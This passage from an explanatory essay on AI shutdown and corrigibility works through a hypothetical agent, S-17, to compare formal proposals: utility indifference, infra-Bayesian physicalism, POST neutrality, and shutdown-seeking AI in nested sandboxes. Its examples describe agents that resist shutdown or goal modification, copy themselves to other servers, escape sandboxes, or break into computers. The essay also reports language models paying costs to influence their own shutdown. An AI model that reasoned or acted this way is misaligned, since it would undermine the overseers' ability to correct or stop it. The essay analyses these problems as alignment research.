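S-17 objects to the operator's plan only under the third translation. All three translations fit everything it has observed, so it has no reason from experience to prefer one. It could give each translation a probability of one third and value two remaining processes at 2/3. But probabilities normally measure uncertainty about facts, and S-17 may already know every fact about the three processes. It still lacks a continuation relation, which it never had to choose under its old theory.

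A centred utility function doesn't avoid the crisis. It needs a marked individual, and the new theory might offer three candidates or none.

### Values without complete worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski questions whether a utility function should be defined over complete worlds. If worlds consist of quarks, such a function has to contain instructions for recognising everything the agent cares about, such as beauty or consciousness. If the agent is selfish, the function would also need instructions for recognising the agent.

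Demski's alternative starts from *events*, which are things the agent can think about, whether they concern quarks or chairs. He uses a framework named after Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. The agent can join events with "and" and "or" and can negate them. Each event with a probability above zero also has a desirability, U. If A and B can't both happen, these numbers must satisfy

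$$U(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,U(A) + P(B)\,U(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

Suppose S-17 thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it will keep running and finish its task, which it values at 10, and a 10 per cent chance that it will keep running but fail, which it values at 2. The desirability of "I keep running" is then (0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 2)/0.4 = 8. If "I am shut down" has a desirability of 3, S-17 prefers to keep running, and it reaches this preference without evaluating a complete world. A complete world would be an event that settles every detail, and the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms assume that no such event exists, because more detail can always be added.

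Since events are whatever the agent can think about, they can include "I keep running" and "my program on Friday will be the one I have now". Demski doesn't develop this use of the framework. He mentions beliefs about one's place in the universe only in passing, as a minor exception to the view he is criticising.

The framework does change what happens in an ontological crisis. When S-17 learns about its three processes, it doesn't have to translate its old values into terms of processes. It can add "one process stops" to the events it already considers. If it is 50 per cent confident that it would still be running with two processes, and nothing else about the outcome matters to it, the new event has a desirability of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5. But the axioms don't determine the 50 per cent. They require only that S-17's probabilities and desirabilities be consistent with each other, so the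 question of what counts as "I" is now about its probabilities instead of its utilities.

In a more general criticism beneath the post, a reviewer agrees that the problem is real but considers the framework at best a hint of a solution until someone explains what language the agent builds its events in and how it revises their desirability as it learns. Demski prefers a version based on *logical induction*, in which an agent may revise its expectations in any way that doesn't let others easily exploit them with a series of bets.

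His other argument is that utility functions over worlds are usually supposed to be computable, which excludes some preferences that seem reasonable. His example is about pressing a button, but the simplest desire to run forever isn't computable either, because a program that searches an infinite history for a shutdown will never finish if there isn't one. Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition also ruled out this desire.

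An agent that values events needs only a probability that it will run for ever, which it can update as time passes. Suppose S-17 starts with a probability of 0.2 that it will run for ever, 0.4 that it will be shut down within the first year, and 0.4 that it will be shut down later. If it survives the first year, the probability that it will run for ever rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one third. The reviewer doubts that this method works as easily as Demski suggests. For example, if the operator will shut S-17 down as soon as a randomly chosen computer program halts, no algorithm can calculate the exact probability that S-17 runs for ever.

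### Programs that are running

Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism keeps the utility function but applies it to which computations the physical world carries out. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a later revision of the theory, the main motivation was that agents like AIXI give their own observations too much importance. Such an agent can easily believe that physics will change if every pixel in its camera turns the same colour.

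The theory uses lists that give a result for every program under consideration. Only one list is correct, but several may be compatible with everything that physically happens. A computation is running if all the compatible lists agree on its result. If somebody works out 7 × 9 on a calculator, the display depends on the answer, so every compatible list gives 63. If nothing in the universe depends on the answer, a list that gives 42 is also compatible, and the computation isn't running.

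Kosoy and Appel treat the agent as its source code, G, and let its loss function, where lower numbers are better, depend on G. The loss function needs to depend on G if the agent wants to be happy itself, but not if it wants Alice to be happy. "I am still running" then means that the world is still computing how G responds to what it observes. Moving the program to another computer does the agent no harm, and an accurate simulation of it also counts as the agent.

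"I have not been modified" means nearly the same thing. If engineers rewrite the goals in the code, the machine runs a different program, and G has stopped unless it is running elsewhere. A faster program that always gives the same answers should still count as G if the agent's hypotheses include the fact that the two programs agree. Kleene's construction couldn't count the faster program as G.

A selfish agent may have several copies with different experiences. Let L(d) be the loss from a complete life d. Kosoy and Appel define the agent's loss as

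$$\min_{h}\ \max_{d \text{ continues } h} L(d)$$

where h ranges over the histories that its copies have actually lived through. If a copy stops early, the agent assumes the worst possible continuation for it. The agent then counts only the copy that does best. Suppose losses range from 0 to 10, a full life for either A or B has a loss of 4, and nothing has yet happened to either copy that would rule out a loss of 10:

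| What the operator does | Loss for copy A | Loss for copy B | The agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes A | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Deletes B | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Deletes both | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Keeps both and makes their lives as bad as possible | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With a centred utility function, A and B voted against each other. Under this specification, they share one loss function because they share their source code, and neither cares which of them the operator deletes. Deleting both is as bad for the agent as the worst possible life. An extra copy can never raise the agent's loss, however miserable that copy is.

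These consequences don't depend on the details of the formula. The original theory requires every loss function to obey a *monotonicity principle*, which says that running more computations can't increase the loss. A hypothesis can establish that a computation is running but not that it isn't, because a closer look at the world might always reveal some tiny process that carries it out. For a selfish agent, death must therefore be the worst outcome. Kosoy and Appel note that this is an obstacle to getting such an agent to shut down.

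The principle also affects an agent that wants a program to stop. Suppose its loss is 1 if program X is running and 0 if it isn't, and it can press a button to stop X. Like Wyeth and Hutter's agent, an infra-Bayesian agent judges each choice by the worst probability distribution in a set. That set always includes a distribution in which X is running somewhere. The agent therefore expects a loss of 1 whether or not it presses the button, so it has no reason to press it. If X is the agent's own program, the agent can't act on a desire to be shut down.

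Kosoy and Appel call this "an odd state of affairs", because people can imagine worlds that they would consider worse than nothing. They suggest that humans may not be perfect physicalists, that the formalism may be wrong, or that we might have to accept the consequence. They also suggest that an agent can never be sure what death is like, because it hasn't died. It would then give some probability to an "afterlife", which would make death better than the worst possible life. But an agent that reasoned this way would choose shutdown only because it doubted that shutdown was the end.

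*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the requirement by changing how the agent gets from beliefs about physics to beliefs about computations. Roughly, the new rule starts from the possibilities in which no more computations are running than the physics requires, so a hypothesis can establish that a program isn't running. If the button stops X nine times out of ten, an agent that wants X to stop expects a loss of 0.1 if it presses and 1 if it doesn't, so it presses. A selfish agent can also care about more than its best-off copy. A and B still can't want opposite things, though, because the loss function depends on their source code, which is the same. In this theory "I" refers to a program, so the loss function can't express the desire that *this* copy survive and not the other.

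A drawback of the revision is that learning something can now add possibilities that the agent had previously excluded. An agent that treated every combination of physics and computation as possible would confidently conclude that the two had no connection, so it would not count any program as running, including its own.

Neither version includes a proof that a physicalist agent would learn to act well, and a proof would need further assumptions, such as that nobody has tampered with the agent's memory. The original theory also assumes that the agent can read its own source code. Kosoy and Appel leave uncertainty about the code to future work, so for now an agent that can't read its own code has nothing to put in place of G.

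## Specifications that make the agent neutral about shutdown

A designer who can't decide what an agent should count as itself might try to build an agent that is neutral about its own shutdown. The specification still has to identify which event is the agent's shutdown, and the main proposals do this in different ways.

### The guard with the detonator

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A clever AI would stop the guard before betraying us. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as betraying us successfully, it would probably leave the detonator alone, because seizing it would add a step that could go wrong.

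He gets this result by correcting the utility function u. Let X be the event that sets off the explosives, and take all the worlds with the same history up to the moment when X either happens or doesn't. Write U(E₁) for the average utility of the worlds in which it happens, weighted by their probabilities, and U(E₀) for the average of the others. The corrected function v is the same as u in worlds without an explosion. In worlds with one, it is

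$$v(w) = u(w) - U(E_1) + U(E_0)$$

Suppose S-17 expects a utility of 10 if the explosives don't go off. If they do, either someone else finishes its task, which is worth 4, or nobody does, which is worth 0. These are equally likely, so the average is 2. The correction adds 8 to both, making them 12 and 8, which raises the average to 10. Before the correction, S-17 would have given up as much as 6.4 units of utility to cut the chance of an explosion from 90 to 10 per cent, since its expected utility would have risen from 2.8 to 9.2. After the correction, its expected utility is 10 at either probability, so it would give up nothing.

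Armstrong's v is an ordinary world utility function. X is an event such as the explosion of a particular charge, and the formula doesn't identify the machine on top of that charge as the agent. If S-17 turned out to be running in another building, it would ignore the charge and go on protecting its real power supply. Somebody has to connect X to the right machine, as the engineer did by wiring the controller in the sceptics' account of action without "I". The correction also works for modification if X is the operator rewriting the agent's goals.

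Under v, each history is worth what it would have been worth without the explosion, so the agent plans as if it will never be shut down. Suppose S-17 can choose between two chemical processes. One is worth 10 but releases poison if anyone stops it halfway, and the other is worth 9 and is safe to interrupt. S-17 picks the first, even if the guard will almost certainly stop it. The correction also doesn't affect what the agent does after X, because by then it adds the same amount to every world still possible, so S-17 carries on with its task if the charge turns out to be a dud.

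Nate Soares and colleagues asked for more than this in *Corrigibility* (2015). In Thorstad's list of their conditions, a *corrigible* agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' control as it changes. An agent with Armstrong's correction wouldn't give up even 0.1 units to repair a broken shutdown button, because a working button is worth nothing to it. Thornley reports in *The shutdown problem* (2024) that Soares and colleagues found several ways in which agents of this kind fail to be shutdownable.

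Armstrong warns that if the AI works out in advance that the explosion is certain, the correction requires it to divide zero by zero, so he recommends tying X to something like a quantum measurement. He also thinks humans probably couldn't sort the possible worlds into the right groups, and that leaving the job to the AI would be risky. Finally, he warns that a self-improving AI might keep the correction but raise the value of betrayal in worlds where X never comes up.

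Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, proposes a condition that sounds similar but is much weaker. An agent has existential indifference if, whenever two worlds differ only in whether it is operating, the difference in their utility equals the difference in how well they achieve its goal. In the earlier formula U = T + λR, this means that λ is zero. The agent that valued only its task met this condition, and it resisted shutdown whenever no successor was ready. Mao acknowledges that an AI devoted to preserving knowledge "may resist" an unjustified shutdown.

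Mao would block such reasoning by forbidding the agent to treat its own existence as a variable in its plans, but concedes that a capable agent could plan for "task continuity" instead. Mao's evidence is a set of scores for the language in 600 texts by AI models, plus a fine-tuned model whose scores moved in the predicted direction. This shows that models can learn to write calmly about ending, but not what they would do if someone tried to turn them off. Mao admits that a system could feign indifference while secretly preferring to continue.

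### Why it is hard to have no preference

Thornley wants agents that shut down when someone presses the button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero doesn't interfere with shutdown because it doesn't know that anyone could turn it off, but an agent that does know might interfere. Thornley would want a button even for an agent that served us well, because we might only manage to give it a de re desire, meaning a desire for the particular things we want now. If our wants changed, we would need to turn it off and build another.

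His First Theorem, which Thorstad objected to, says that an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and an agent that prefers to be shut down will try to cause it. The theorem covers more than agents that maximise expected utility. Its most important condition is that an agent that prefers one outcome to another also prefers to make the first more likely. So an agent that meets his conditions can leave the button alone only if it has no preference between the outcomes.

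The Second Theorem shows how rarely that can happen if the agent's preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts. Its trajectory, the course of its operation from start to shutdown, can be short or long, and it can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either case. For a given length, it prefers more facts to fewer. Suppose it is indifferent between a short trajectory with 3 facts and a long one with 2. Since it prefers a long trajectory with 3 facts to a long one with 2, it must also prefer the long trajectory with 3 facts to the short one with 3. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short trajectory and at most one long trajectory. Of the 36 possible pairs, it can lack a preference in at most 6, and each of the other 30 could give it a reason to interfere with the button.

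Thornley's Third Theorem shows why an agent may interfere with shutdown even when it must give something up to do so. Suppose the agent would rather discover 3, 5 and 8 facts on three successive days than 4, 5 and 5, because it is willing to give up one fact now for three later. Suppose it would also rather discover 4, 5 and 5 than 4 and 5 followed by shutdown. It must then prefer 3, 5 and 8 to 4 and 5 followed by shutdown, so it will give up a fact on the first day to avoid shutdown on the third. The same follows if it is indifferent between 4, 5 and 5 and 4 and 5 followed by shutdown. More patient agents will give up more to avoid shutdown, and agents without any patience would be of little use.

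Designers could also train the agent to dislike tampering with the button. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident the dislike was general and strong enough, since we are still bad at predicting what AI systems will do.

### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley would give up completeness. People often lack a preference between two options without being indifferent, which Thornley calls a *preferential gap*. Someone who can't choose between a week in Lisbon and a week in the Alps may still be unable to choose after learning that the hotel in the Alps includes breakfast. If she had been indifferent, she would now prefer the Alps.

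If its preferences can have gaps, the fact-finding agent can lack a preference in all 36 pairs. It can prefer a long trajectory with 3 facts to a long one with 2, yet have no preference between either of them and a short one with 3. Thornley proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories*, or POST. These agents would care how well they do while running, but have no preference about how long they run.

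POST isn't quite enough to keep an agent from resisting shutdown, because an agent with no preference between two options might choose either, including the one that blocks the button. Most actions also leave the trajectory length uncertain. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025, last revised July 2026), Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply a stronger property, Neutrality+. An agent with this property maximises expected utility but ignores the probability distribution over trajectory lengths.

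A simple way to illustrate this is to give each length ℓ a fixed weight w, whatever the agent does, and to compare acts by

$$\sum_{\ell} w_\ell \; E[u \mid A, \ell]$$

Suppose S-17 will run for either one day or ten, and that resisting shutdown costs it one unit of work:

| | Value of one day | Value of ten days | Chance of ten days | Ordinary expected utility | With equal fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
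| Leave the button alone | 4 | 40 | 0.5 | 22 | 22 |
| Resist | 3 | 39 | 0.9 | 35.4 | 21 |

An ordinary agent resists, but the neutral agent doesn't, whatever fixed weights it uses, because resisting does worse at both lengths. The neutral agent would still choose a plan that disabled the button as a side effect if the plan earned an extra unit at both lengths. Neutrality removes the agent's reason to sacrifice anything for a longer life, but it doesn't add a reason to keep the button working.

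Neutrality also removes some harmless reasons to act. If the second row were "Service the cooling system", and doing so made a fatal breakdown less likely, a neutral S-17 wouldn't do it. Thorstad calls such losses a "safety tax" and compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he'll be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail. That reasoning ignores the fact that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent makes the same mistake when it ignores its effect on its own lifespan, although its designer wants it to. The designer can recover some of the loss by having someone else do the maintenance.

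### Coins in a grid

The training method rewards agents for doing well at each length, but penalises them for repeatedly choosing the same length. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025) tested this on simple agents that move around a grid collecting coins and can press a button to delay the end of the game.

Neutrality is measured by how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the available lengths:

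$$-\sum_{\ell} P(\ell)\,\log_2 P(\ell)$$

With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a split of 90 to 10 scores 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0. Usefulness is the coins the agent collects in a game of a given length divided by the most it could have collected at that length, averaged over the lengths it plays. The agents learned to score well on both measures.

These measures don't capture the drawback that worries Thorstad. In his example, the game lasts two steps or five, and only the longer game leaves time to collect both coins. A standard agent delays the end and collects both every time. A neutral agent collects both only about half the time, yet both agents get a perfect usefulness score. Even if the longer game held a thousand coins, the neutral agent would still choose the shorter one about half the time.

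Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the training to neural networks and to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The networks scored 11 or 18 per cent higher on usefulness than conventionally trained ones, depending on the learning algorithm. The language models then faced a new kind of situation, in which they could pay a cost to influence when shutdown happened. These are the results in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*:

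| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The second row looks much better than the first. After training, the models rarely leaned towards paying, but Qwen still had a 30 per cent chance of paying on an average prompt. A neutral agent would never pay, because the cost makes it worse off at every length. Some of the remaining probability might be a side effect of training the models to choose at random. The operator of a more powerful system would want this probability to be much closer to zero.

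### Whose trajectory is it?

Thornley defines a trajectory as a sequence of environment states and the agent's actions. Many individuals may share the environment, but the actions are those of one agent, and the trajectory's length depends on when that agent shuts down. A trajectory is therefore very close to a centred world. If the operator deletes copy A at noon and keeps copy B, the same world contains a short trajectory for A and a longer one for B.

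If both copies satisfy POST, they have no reason to vote against each other, because neither has a preference between stopping and continuing. The news "I am A" also no longer matters, because the copy learns from it only that its trajectory will be short, which a neutral agent ignores.

No single utility function can represent these preferences, with or without centres. A function that assigned numbers to both short and long trajectories would rank them or make them equal, so the preferences it represented would be complete. POST needs something more like a separate function for each length, with no way to compare a 5 from one with a 5 from another. It therefore leaves out the comparison needed to determine how bad shutdown is for the agent.

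The proposal still requires someone to choose a continuation relation, which includes deciding whether a trajectory ends when the agent moves to a new machine. It also doesn't cover modification. If the operator rewrites S-17's goals but leaves it on for the same ten days, the trajectories with and without the rewrite have the same length, so POST allows S-17 to prefer the one without it and to use resources to prevent the rewrite. Thornley notes that he is asking for less than corrigibility, which would require an agent to let people modify it. An operator could avoid this problem by shutting S-17 down and starting a modified system in its place.

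### Wanting to reach the off switch

Thornley's definition excludes agents that try to cause their own shutdown. Thorstad drops that requirement because it may be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. Some theorists go further and make shutdown the agent's goal. The version of AIXI with only negative rewards was such an agent. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that an agent that turns itself off at once is fairly safe but not very useful.

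Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, tries to get useful work from the AI before it shuts down. He credits Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson with the closest earlier version. Their *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2025) proposed making the shutdown button reachable only through dangerous capabilities, or offering access to it in exchange for finished tasks. In Conitzer's version, the AI's primary goal is to be shut down, and its secondary goal is to be helpful. It runs inside two nested sandboxes, or barriers between a program and the rest of the world. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak and has a simple, reliable off switch outside it.

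The designers try to ensure that any dangerous ability would also let the AI open the inner sandbox. For example, they could set up a web page that opens it when anyone visits. An AI that gained free access to the web, or that could talk a person into visiting the page, could reach the switch at once. Other developers have proposed tripwires that monitor an AI for dangerous thoughts or actions. An AI with Conitzer's goal would want to set these off, while other AIs may try to avoid doing so.

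An AI whose goal is to be shut down could pursue that goal in harmful ways. It might blow up the world. Before shutting down, it might rearrange things so that its plan can't fail, or launch other AI systems to make sure that it stays off. If it couldn't reach the switch, it might behave so alarmingly that its operators turned it off. If its goal were only to press the button, it might find a way to press it without shutting down, and then keep pressing it to be sure. Conitzer suggests making the goal "to press the button and thereby shut itself down", and asking for this to happen quickly and gracefully, though he admits that those words are hard to define precisely.

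He also gives an informal proof that the plan would work under certain assumptions. As a simplified example, suppose an AI can escape the inner sandbox from level 7 on some scale and becomes dangerous at level 10. If its developers try a system at level 8, it escapes and turns itself off, and they learn to stop there. The plan requires the developers to have foreseen every dangerous ability, the AI to press the button immediately, and everyone to refrain from building anything stronger afterwards. Progress must also come in small steps, because developers who go straight from level 6 to level 11 get no warning. Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong". He worries that developers would respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and starting again.

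An AI might also spend all its time looking for a way to get shut down. Suppose that shutdown is worth 100 to it and an hour of useful work is worth 1. It should then search only while an hour's search has more than a 1 per cent chance of success. Conitzer thinks designers can arrange for an AI to give up after a short while, but that seems to require shutdown to be worth only a finite amount of work. If shutdown always came first, the AI would keep searching as long as it had any chance of success.

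### Standing beside the button

Even a designer who wants an AI to seek shutdown may train it to do something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies agents that learn what to value from human choices. People often choose things as a means to an end. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream for her health, an assistant watching her may conclude that she likes the taste. Common training methods make this mistake by rewarding the agent for reaching states that a person expects to lead to good things.

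The main example has three states. The agent starts in a waiting state, which gives no reward and takes, say, 100 steps on average to leave. It then passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a reward of 100, and returns to the waiting state. A full round takes about 102 steps and gives a total reward of 99, or 0.97 per step. If the learned reward is correct except that it assigns 5 to the intermediate state, a full round averages (5 + 100)/102, or about 1.03 per step, by the learned reward, while staying in the intermediate state gives 5 per step. So the agent stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

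Ibarz and colleagues saw something similar in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player climbs a ladder to reach a key. Getting the key finishes the level and ends the game, so an agent with a learned reward stayed on the top rung.

Shutdown has the same structure, because the agent can reach it only once. If people want the agent to turn itself off, they will approve when it moves towards the switch, and a careless training method will reward the approach. The agent may then stay on so that it can keep approaching. Training it to shut down would have given it a final desire to keep running. Marklund and colleagues only sketch this case, and their theorem about small errors covers just the three-state example. Still, the case is a serious problem for plans that rely on teaching an AI to want shutdown, because trainers who are better at recognising progress towards the switch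 will have more of it to reward.

### A copy on another server

An agent can be neutral about its shutdown and still care about what happens afterwards. Thornley lists copying oneself to new servers among the ways an AI might resist being turned off, and POST doesn't clearly prevent it. Suppose S-17 knows that the operator will shut it down tonight whatever it does. It can do 4 units of work today, or do 3 and leave behind a copy that will do another 30. The two trajectories have the same length, so POST permits a preference between them. If S-17 values only the work done before its shutdown, it prefers 4 to 3 and doesn't make the copy. If it also counts the work done afterwards, it prefers 33 to 4 and makes the copy.

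In his Third Theorem, Thornley assumes that the agent cares only about how well it does at each step up to shutdown, and about when shutdown comes. This assumption excludes the second kind of goal, but training an agent to be neutral about trajectory length doesn't exclude it. A designer could define a trajectory as lasting until the last copy stops. S-17 would then have no preference between leaving a copy and leaving none. The designer would still need to decide whether a retrained successor counts as a copy.

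Armstrong's agent plans as if the explosives won't go off, so it has no reason to keep a backup in case they do. It may make copies anyway, because two machines can do more work than one, and those copies will survive the explosion unless X covers them too. It also has no reason to spend extra resources on helpers with the same correction, so if helpers that defend themselves take fewer resources to build, it will build those. An agent with Mao's existential indifference would let a better successor replace it, but it would want to leave a copy running if no better system were available to pursue its goal.

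A shutdown-seeking agent can't use an exact copy to survive, since the copy would also want its own shutdown. But if each wants only its own shutdown, neither has a final reason to care whether other systems keep running, including any it launched to keep itself off. Conitzer counts the ability to launch new systems among the dangerous abilities that must let the agent open the inner sandbox. He adds that, according to some decision theories, the agent should help similar AIs shut down before it stops, because helping them is evidence that they would do the same for it. He suggests giving the agent the goal of shutting down "without outside help from other AIs". If the designer instead gave it the goal that no copy run anywhere, the agent would have a reason to break into other people's computers to look for copies.
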